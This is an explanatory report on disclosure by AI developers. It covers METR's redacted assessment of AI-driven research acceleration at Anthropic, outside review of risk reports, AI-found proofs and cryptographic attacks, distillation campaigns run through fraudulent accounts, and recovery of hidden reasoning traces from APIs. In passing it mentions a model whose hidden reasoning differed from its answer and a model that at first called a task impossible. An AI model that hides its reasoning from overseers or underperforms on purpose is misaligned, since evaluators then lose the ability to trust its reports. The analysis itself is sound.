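| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

Each point represents one piece of information about how the company built its main model, what the model is like, or what happens after release. The mean fell from 58 in 2024, but the researchers changed both the questions and the set of companies, so the real change may be larger or smaller.

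The scores measure disclosure rather than safety, so a company earns the same credit for publishing a frightening test result as for publishing a reassuring one. That is right for an index of transparency, but it makes the scores a poor guide to which model to trust. Because the index counts items, it is also hard to see whether the most important one is missing. In November 2026 Anthropic, which has the highest score of the companies with the strongest models, allowed publication of an unusually detailed assessment of its own research but removed most of the key evidence.

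### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. If models do a growing share of building their successors, progress could become too fast for anyone to test each model properly. The size of the speedup is therefore evidence of a risk that exists even if nobody misuses the models.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR's report listing the internal data Anthropic gave them, which included measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, the test scores of unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work,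 and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

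| How METR calculated the speed-up | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| Range under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

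METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, that share means AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR called its guess substantially uncertain, but it was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic saw signs that this might change soon.

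Some evidence of risk depends on information that only a company has. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos, the rate of progress had not changed. Recent internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

#### The redactions

METR's evaluators state in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and told them it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

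Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A competitor would want these because an estimate of how much Anthropic gains from better methods would help it decide whether to hire researchers or buy chips, and a list of bottlenecks would show it where its own work was likely to slow down.

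The rule about publishing safety work gives no useful answer here because the same figures are both evidence of a danger that the public has an interest in understanding and information that could bring that danger closer. Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for companies to slow the pace of development. Withholding information that would speed up competitors is consistent with that call, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both commercial sensitivity and usefulness to malicious people as reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work.

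### How a reviewer can vouch for redacted evidence

As an alternative to full publication, Anthropic lets an outside organisation review the complete report and the data behind it and reach its own conclusion. The company then decides what to remove from the public version, and the reviewer tells the public whether the missing passages mattered to the conclusion. The reviewer needs an agreement in advance that it may do this, because otherwise the company could also prevent it from warning the public that important evidence was removed.

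METR has worked this way at least since October 2025. Anthropic gave it drafts with and without redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers of that report therefore know that little of importance is missing, while readers of the November assessment know that a great deal is and can treat the published evidence as only part of the case.

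A reviewer can also correct the impression a company gives. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

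The public sentence may have been literally true, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it how close the estimate was to the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

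A conclusion can also be right when the published case for it is weak. METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and too coarse a set of answers, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. If METR had announced only that it agreed with Anthropic, readers would not have learned that the report's evidence was inadequate or why METR accepted the conclusion anyway.

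### Where outside review fails

Readers still have to trust the reviewer's judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another competent group might have read the same documents and estimated 1.4. Trust is easy to justify when a reviewer only has to confirm that a number in a report matches a number in a database. Estimating how much AI has sped up research is much more like an ordinary scientific dispute, where the usual remedy is to let other scientists see the data.

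The value of a reviewer's approval falls quickly if readers doubt its independence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that Heron's next version is dangerous. A good reviewer approves 95% of safe models and mistakenly approves 10% of dangerous ones. After approval, the chance of danger is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 10%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the reviewer would approve anything. The reviewer would approve 37% of dangerous models and 96.5% of safe ones, and an approved model would have about a 28% chance of being dangerous. If the evidence is published, outsiders can check the reviewer's work and reduce that doubt. Cotra gives this as one of the main arguments for publishing as much evidence as possible, since companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

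METR has some protection against this problem. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. METR also contradicted the emphasis of a public statement, so its findings were not simply convenient for the company. But a business that sells AI may not much mind a finding that its models are improving fast.

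METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even a well-funded evaluator needs that access to do its work.

The company also decides what the reviewer may investigate, and a statement about redactions cannot cover evidence the reviewer never saw. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR told readers about the cancelled check, but if a company steered a reviewer away from a question at the start, the reviewer might not know there was anything to report.

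Closer access can reduce this last problem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, but kept the authority to require some redactions. Solaiman, who developed the gradient of release, commented that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Others cannot repeat the redacted parts of METR's assessment.

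Evaluators can sometimes publish much more. METR's investigation of the July breach at Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods. It left out the prompts and code, but Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators can. An investigation of one incident probably reveals less about how to train a model than an assessment of a whole research programme does.

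### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn a great deal from staff, who know which documents exist and which results worried their colleagues. A dispute at OpenAI is therefore relevant beyond the people involved. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

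OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

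Without the messages, outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth. A company that gives evaluators confidential information needs rules about how staff pass it on, and someone can break such a rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI also did not stop METR from releasing its critical report on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring less than two weeks after the announcement. But an employee deciding whether to mention an awkward result to an evaluator will think about what happened to these three, whatever the reason for it. If the rules on what staff may tell evaluators are vague, employees are safest saying little, and the evaluator may then vouch for a report without learning what is missing from it.

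### Parliament's request for the missing evidence

The biologists who restricted their data let other researchers apply for access. Anthropic has not offered anything similar for the evidence it removed from METR's assessment. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to the company to request the full report.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said on the company's behalf that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

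Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of the public version, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee responsible for scrutinising AI. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. In the United States, Mowshowitz has supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company, while also accepting the redactions if there would otherwise be no report.

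Byrne's request is hard to refuse on the grounds Anthropic has given, because a committee that keeps the report confidential will not speed up any rival. The remaining objection is that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Members of a parliamentary committee and their staff do not work under the security that protects a company's most valuable methods. Anthropic could partly address this by letting a few members read the report in a secure room without taking a copy. The members would probably need technical advisers to understand it, since METR's specialists found the evidence ambiguous.

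## Publishing discoveries made with unreleased models

A company can publish a mathematical proof in full while keeping secret the model that found it and how that model was trained. Readers don't have to trust the company, because the published argument contains all the evidence for the result. By contrast, readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic have to trust METR, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence.

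OpenAI and Anthropic published discoveries made with unreleased models several times in the autumn of 2026. A proof settles only whether such a result is true. Outsiders may also want to know whether the AI found it with as little human help as the company says, and whether anyone else could repeat the process.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Given *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", the task is to decide whether any assignment of values meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that there is a fixed number *c* above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. Many results about how hard other problems are depended on this hypothesis.

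On 26 October OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the running time. Leaving out less important factors, it is

2^(*K* × *n* × log log *n* / √log *n*)

where *K* is a constant. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.13 for 2^10,000 variables.

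The algorithm is therefore useless in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version with this running time just tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input of that size. OpenAI's paper does not give the figure, but Szeider could work it out from the paper alone.

OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which it had also formalised in Lean. Neither company released the model that found its algorithm.

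Anyone can download OpenAI's files and run the checker. If Lean accepts them, the theorem follows from the definitions in the code, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to check what the formal statement says. A careless definition of "algorithm", for example, could make a valid proof worthless. Szeider examined OpenAI's statement and found that it expresses the intended result, though with a slightly slower running time than the paper gives. The computer check therefore confirms that the hypothesis is false, but not the exact running time in the paper.

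Some AI-produced results come without this check. OpenAI released 712 papers on 6 October, and only some had Lean proofs. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains that it can be very laborious to formalise steps too obvious for a mathematician to mention, such as the fact that a computer can quickly combine a few strings of bits.

Other researchers soon simplified the published argument. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that gave up some speed, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's for understanding the result. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simplification a month later. None of this work required access to either company's internal model. Publicly available models can help too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow responds to complaints that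 OpenAI's 712 papers were badly written, and reports that Claude wrote up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model.

OpenAI described its October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to help examine the refutation of their hypothesis. The description is fair, but publishing the manuscripts as raw data leaves much of the work of understanding them to people who do not have the model. Even Anthropic's paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

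### The elliptic-curve seeds

A discovery can also be easy to check without a formal proof. Many websites prove their identity with digital signatures based on elliptic curves, a kind of equation. The US standard of 2000 built its curves from seeds, 160-bit numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected the agency had chosen seeds that produced curves it could break. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available account was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a humorous phrase.

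Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude where the seeds came from, without mentioning the phrase. In under 30 minutes, the model traced them to an ordinary random number generator that started from the time on a computer's clock.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had organised a bounty for the answer, wrote a separate program to test this. The program starts the generator at a given second, takes its output 20 bytes at a time and tries each piece as a seed. When the generator starts at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd piece is the seed of P-256, one of the standard curves.

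The chance that any candidate would match a particular seed by coincidence is about 4 in 10³⁷. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, and taking the first 10,000 pieces for every second of 1997 and 1998 gives only about 6 × 10¹¹ candidates.

The same kind of arithmetic makes a hidden weakness much less plausible. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, considers a known technique that would have required about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds to choose from. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds. Even if the agency could pick any of those seconds, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it had only about 2³⁰ choices.

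The answer is incomplete, because about half the seeds that meet the known rules never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda found no good explanation. But anyone can now investigate this with an ordinary computer, and Valsorda confirmed the main result without learning anything about how Anthropic trained its model.

### How much the AI did, and whether others can repeat it

Anthropic states that its model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens (fragments of words). Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Lean, a proof checker, cannot confirm any of this, because it would accept the same file if mathematicians had written it.

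OpenAI has made a false claim of discovery before. In October 2025 one of its vice-presidents announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the website Live in the Future, the model had only found solutions that were already published. The mathematics was correct, so checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake. In Computational Complexity's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Fortnow similarly expects that once academic departments use statements about AI assistance to judge job candidates, people will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. A company that sells AI has even more to gain from understating human help.

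Anthropic offered better evidence for an attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. Its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, discovered the attack. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reproduces a researcher's messages to the model, including the typos. The model's first runs ended with statements that the task was impossible, until the researcher pushed it to try harder. It then worked for three days with only three substantive messages, which told it to keep the same target and look for something new. Anthropic also published the model's written reasoning from the session that produced the main idea. Readers can use this material to judge the company's claim that the discovery was almost entirely autonomous, but they have to trust that Anthropic left out nothing important.

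Repeating the process behind a discovery would require the model that made it. A published prompt helps only partly, because outsiders have to try it on other models. Scientific American reports that OpenAI released the prompt behind one of its proofs, including some quirky tricks for getting better answers. Outsiders could sometimes repeat one stage if it used a model available to them. In September, OpenAI used an internal model to prove a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It then translated the proof into Lean with GPT-6 Astra, which customers can use. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the translation took 17 hours.

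A list of successes does not give a success rate. A model that solved 700 problems out of 700 and a model that solved 700 out of 7,000 would both produce 700 papers. A government trying to judge how soon AI could automate research needs to know how many problems the model attempted, even though that number doesn't matter to a mathematician who wants to use one of the theorems.

### Credit for earlier human work

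People can check a proof without learning whose ideas it uses. On 26 October OpenAI also released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit.

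OpenAI can correct the credits without changing the argument, but finding out what the credits should be is harder. Human authors can usually name the papers that gave them an idea, and colleagues can question them about it. A model may have learned the idea from training data that the company keeps secret. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper has 92 references, but a bibliography compiled for a finished proof does not necessarily show where the proof's ideas came from.

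The Navier–Stokes proof led to a sharper dispute. According to Scientific American, it relied on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The night before OpenAI announced the proof, another mathematician, Buckmaster, announced a related result obtained with an Anthropic employee. Buckmaster also made public allegations against OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identifies the wider issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Only the company has the records that would show what information its model had received. Researchers who doubt the company's account may keep their best ideas away from its products, which would make mathematics more secretive even as AI companies publish more proofs.

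### Flaws that are dangerous to publish at once

Publishing a software flaw immediately can endanger people, which is rarely true of a theorem. Security researchers therefore use coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maker privately, agree on a deadline, often about 90 days, and publish the details after the maker has had time to distribute a fix. Without a deadline, the maker might do nothing while someone else found and exploited the flaw.

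AI makes this harder by finding so many flaws at once. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run in which a cyber model found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Each could let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The model had not been released to the public, and the run cost about $1,280 per flaw, according to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

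OpenAI's system also drafted repairs, which helps considerably, but maintainers have to check each one because a bad repair can break working machines. At a hypothetical rate of 20 a week, checking 948 would take about 47 weeks, far longer than a 90-day deadline. Secrecy was also of limited use for some of the flaws. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already discussing a third of the flaws publicly.

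In August 2026, Z.ai's public list of flaws found by GLM-5.3 contained 2,436 flaws across 269 projects. A public list puts pressure on maintainers and helps outsiders assess the company's claims about its model, but it can also direct attackers to weak projects. A project's name and a severity rating help attackers much less than working attack code does. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in the same month, after a short delay. From then on, anyone could search the same projects with the same model, so maintainers had to assume that attackers could find any unrepaired flaw.

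Weaknesses in cryptography can take even longer to fix. Mythos Preview also found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published the attack on 28 July. This was a fairly easy case because nobody had deployed HAWK.

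If a model broke a widely used cipher, a few weeks' notice before publication would not be enough. Banks, browser makers and equipment manufacturers would have to change their systems, and anyone who had stored intercepted messages could still read them after those changes. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers need to decide how to handle such a discovery, but does not propose a procedure.

### Who benefits from early knowledge

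A company that publishes its discoveries but keeps the model private chooses what everyone else learns and when. Anthropic's model found the 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October, and Anthropic published it on 27 October, the day after OpenAI's announcement. During those eleven days, other researchers kept relying on a hypothesis that Anthropic had good reason to think was false. This probably did little harm, because the algorithm has no practical use. Knowing how to break a bank's encryption eleven days before anyone else would be far more valuable.

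Two companies refuted the same hypothesis at nearly the same time, which suggests that neither could have kept the result exclusive for long. But both have models that few others can match, so the coincidence is weak evidence of how soon a university or a criminal group would have found the same result. Fortnow asks in Computational Complexity whether universities will reward access to more expensive models. Academics without access to the best internal models face a similar disadvantage when a company chooses to work on their problem.

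Publishing discoveries before the model is public is usually better than withholding them until its release. Early publication let HAWK's designers learn of the weakness before anyone depended on their scheme, and it let mathematicians start simplifying the 3-SAT proof immediately. Releasing the model alongside the discoveries would let more people search for others, but defenders would lose their head start.

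Checking a discovery takes time, whatever the company decides about publishing it. Mythos Preview took about a week to find the attack on weakened AES, and two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic held back details of several other attacks until it had studied them further. The need for checking is a good reason to delay publication, but outsiders cannot tell how many discoveries a company never mentions.

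## How releasing one component affects the others

A disclosure path is a way in which releasing one component gives away another. For example, a company that sells access to a model also supplies its rivals with text to train on, and published weights can contain passages from training data the developer meant to keep private. Research results can be easier to separate from the model, as when OpenAI and Anthropic publish a proof without revealing much about the model that found it.

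The usefulness of one component also depends on access to others. Weights are of little use to someone without the chips to run them, and nobody can repeat an experiment on a model after its developer has changed or withdrawn it.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a model called Heron is unusually good at legal questions and its developers keep the weights secret. A rival sends Heron 50,000 legal questions through the API, discards the poor answers and fine-tunes its own model on the rest, paying for the answers but not for the research that made Heron good at law.

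Companies routinely distil their own models, using a "teacher" model to train a cheaper "student". Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, counts distillation as authorised if it happens within one company or an open model's licence permits it. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the teacher's internal activity, or on the probability it assigned to every possible next word. A customer usually sees only the words the teacher produced, which provide less training information per answer.

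A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes an early example. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. The project needed both Alibaba's weights and OpenAI's outputs, so what the researchers could build depended on both companies' release policies.

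Distillation transfers a model's skills but not most of the method used to produce them. The rival that copied Heron's legal answers has no record of Heron's training data, rewards or failed experiments, and would have to copy again when Heron's successor came out. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. AsiaOne reports that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

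A student model trained on a teacher model's answers also doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims, based on the company's own research, that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. Its explanation is that the student picks up general reasoning, which helps with nearly everything. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but if the claim is right, a company can't prevent the spread of dangerous skills just by filtering answers on dangerous subjects.

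### The dispute over Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company identified the three developers from internet addresses, request details and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger figures for some of them.

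| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These counts are a poor measure of how much the student models learned. Alibaba's figure is nearly 190 times the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train the small versions of R1, and a developer would probably discard much of a collection that large. According to Anthropic, Z.ai used most of its exchanges for another purpose, to clean up material it had already collected.

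Outsiders can do little to check who was behind the accounts, because Anthropic holds the records. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. By September, China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

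The Chinese officials are right that the technique is ordinary, and Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate. Anthropic objects to how the developers got access, which it says involved false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. Using these is wrong whatever a developer does with the outputs. The case is harder when a developer pays for an account honestly and breaks only the terms of service, which at both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of outputs to build competing models. Writers and publishers have sued American developers for training on their work without permission, which makes it awkward for those developers to argue that nobody should learn from a text without its owner's consent.

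The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work replied that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues more cautiously that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei said distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the best American models but not level with them.

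Reports from November offer some evidence that Z.ai had benefited from distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, after OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distill. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the new safeguards. But on 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, using a 750-billion-parameter model that already existed as the starting point. According to the company, design changes allow GLM-5.4 to perform as well as models three or four times its size. If that is true, engineering deserves much of the credit. The November reports rely on anonymous sources and don't show how much distillation and engineering each contributed.

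#### From a closed model into published weights

Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3 connects distillation to the argument about releasing weights. Anthropic alleges that before the model's release, Z.ai's researchers made hacking exercises from public records of software flaws and collected solutions from another American company's leading model. They mainly used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the results. They had first tried Claude Fable but gave up because its safeguards against hacking requests spoiled the answers.

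If the allegation is true, a model that anyone can download got some of its hacking skill from a model whose developer had kept the weights secret. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's improvement to post-training, which is consistent with the allegation because distillation usually happens at that stage. The American developer could have limited the damage with stronger safeguards on its server, but by selling access it had already given up some control over how the skill spread.

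#### What the copying company reveals

A company that copies another's model also reveals information about itself. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign to copy its models before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

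Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's answers to the customers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests included video surveillance records and working passwords. Customers who thought they were using a Chinese model were therefore sending private information to an American company, which could read it and later described some of it in public.

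### Hidden reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now show customers only a summary of this working or none of it, partly because the full text is excellent material for training other models. A model trained on the full working can learn how to divide up a problem, which approach to try and when to abandon it, while one trained only on the final answers has to work out the method itself.

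*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which another group put 10,000 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and trained a separate model to guess the hidden reasoning from the answers and summaries. A small Qwen model trained on the answers alone scored 68.4% on the mathematics test MATH-500. With the guessed reasoning added to its training data, it scored 76.0%, making about a quarter fewer mistakes.

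The guesses were approximate but still useful, so a summary reveals part of what it replaces. The experiment used a student model with 7 billion parameters and one mathematics test. A developer whose model already reasons well might gain much less.

Panfilov and colleagues found a flaw that let outsiders recover hidden reasoning from models made by all three companies. The recovered text was about as long as the reasoning the companies billed for, which suggests little was missing, but the researchers had no original to compare it with. Even a perfect copy would show only how the model approaches a problem. A rival could use that to make good guesses about the training, but would not learn which data and rewards produced the behaviour.

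The hidden text also contained other people's secrets. Software developers had posted 6,708 records of AI agents' work online that still contained the encrypted reasoning. The researchers found at least one sensitive item in 328 of these records. The items from real users' sessions included 62 API keys and 33 passwords. The developers could not have removed these secrets from the reasoning because they could not read it.

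The researchers also used the recovered text to investigate whether one company had copied another. When they started Kimi K3's reasoning with a short fragment of Claude's, the rest of its reasoning and its answer became more like Claude's, and some answers were almost identical. This would be consistent with Moonshot having trained Kimi on Claude's reasoning, but it is weak evidence on its own because language models tend to continue in the style of whatever text they are given. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

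Hiding a model's reasoning makes safety research harder, because people use it to understand why the model did something. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave car makers harmless advice on preventing theft, while its hidden reasoning went through the ways thieves get in. There are equally good reasons to keep that text from customers and to let evaluators read it. A company can do both by giving evaluators restricted access to the full reasoning and everyone else a summary.

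### What weights reveal

A developer cannot publish usable weights and keep the architecture secret. A file of weights is a list of tables of numbers, and the size of each table follows from the model's design. Anyone who opens Heron's file and finds 80 sets of tables, each 8,192 numbers wide, knows how many layers the model has and how wide they are. The code for running the model has to specify how the tables fit together. Someone with the files for two models can also compare the numbers and often tell whether one developer started from the other's model.

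Releasing a model's weights leaves much of the training method hidden, because many different training runs could produce tables of weights of the same size. The weights file does not record the order of the data, the settings that kept a long run stable or the experiments that failed.

Weights can also contain pieces of the training data. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, and memorising a passage that appears many times in the data is the easiest way to predict it. In 2021 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published without the training data. They had the model generate hundreds of thousands of passages, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses.

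Those 604 passages were a tiny part of the dataset, and confirming them required the cooperation of the company that held it. The test also can't show that a text was absent from the data. If a model reproduces three pages of a novel, the novelist has good evidence that the book was in the data, but a model that reproduces none of it may have trained on the book without memorising it. Customers can sometimes extract memorised text through an API, but having the weights makes the search much easier because researchers can run the model as often as they like and no filter blocks the output.

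### Knowing that something is possible

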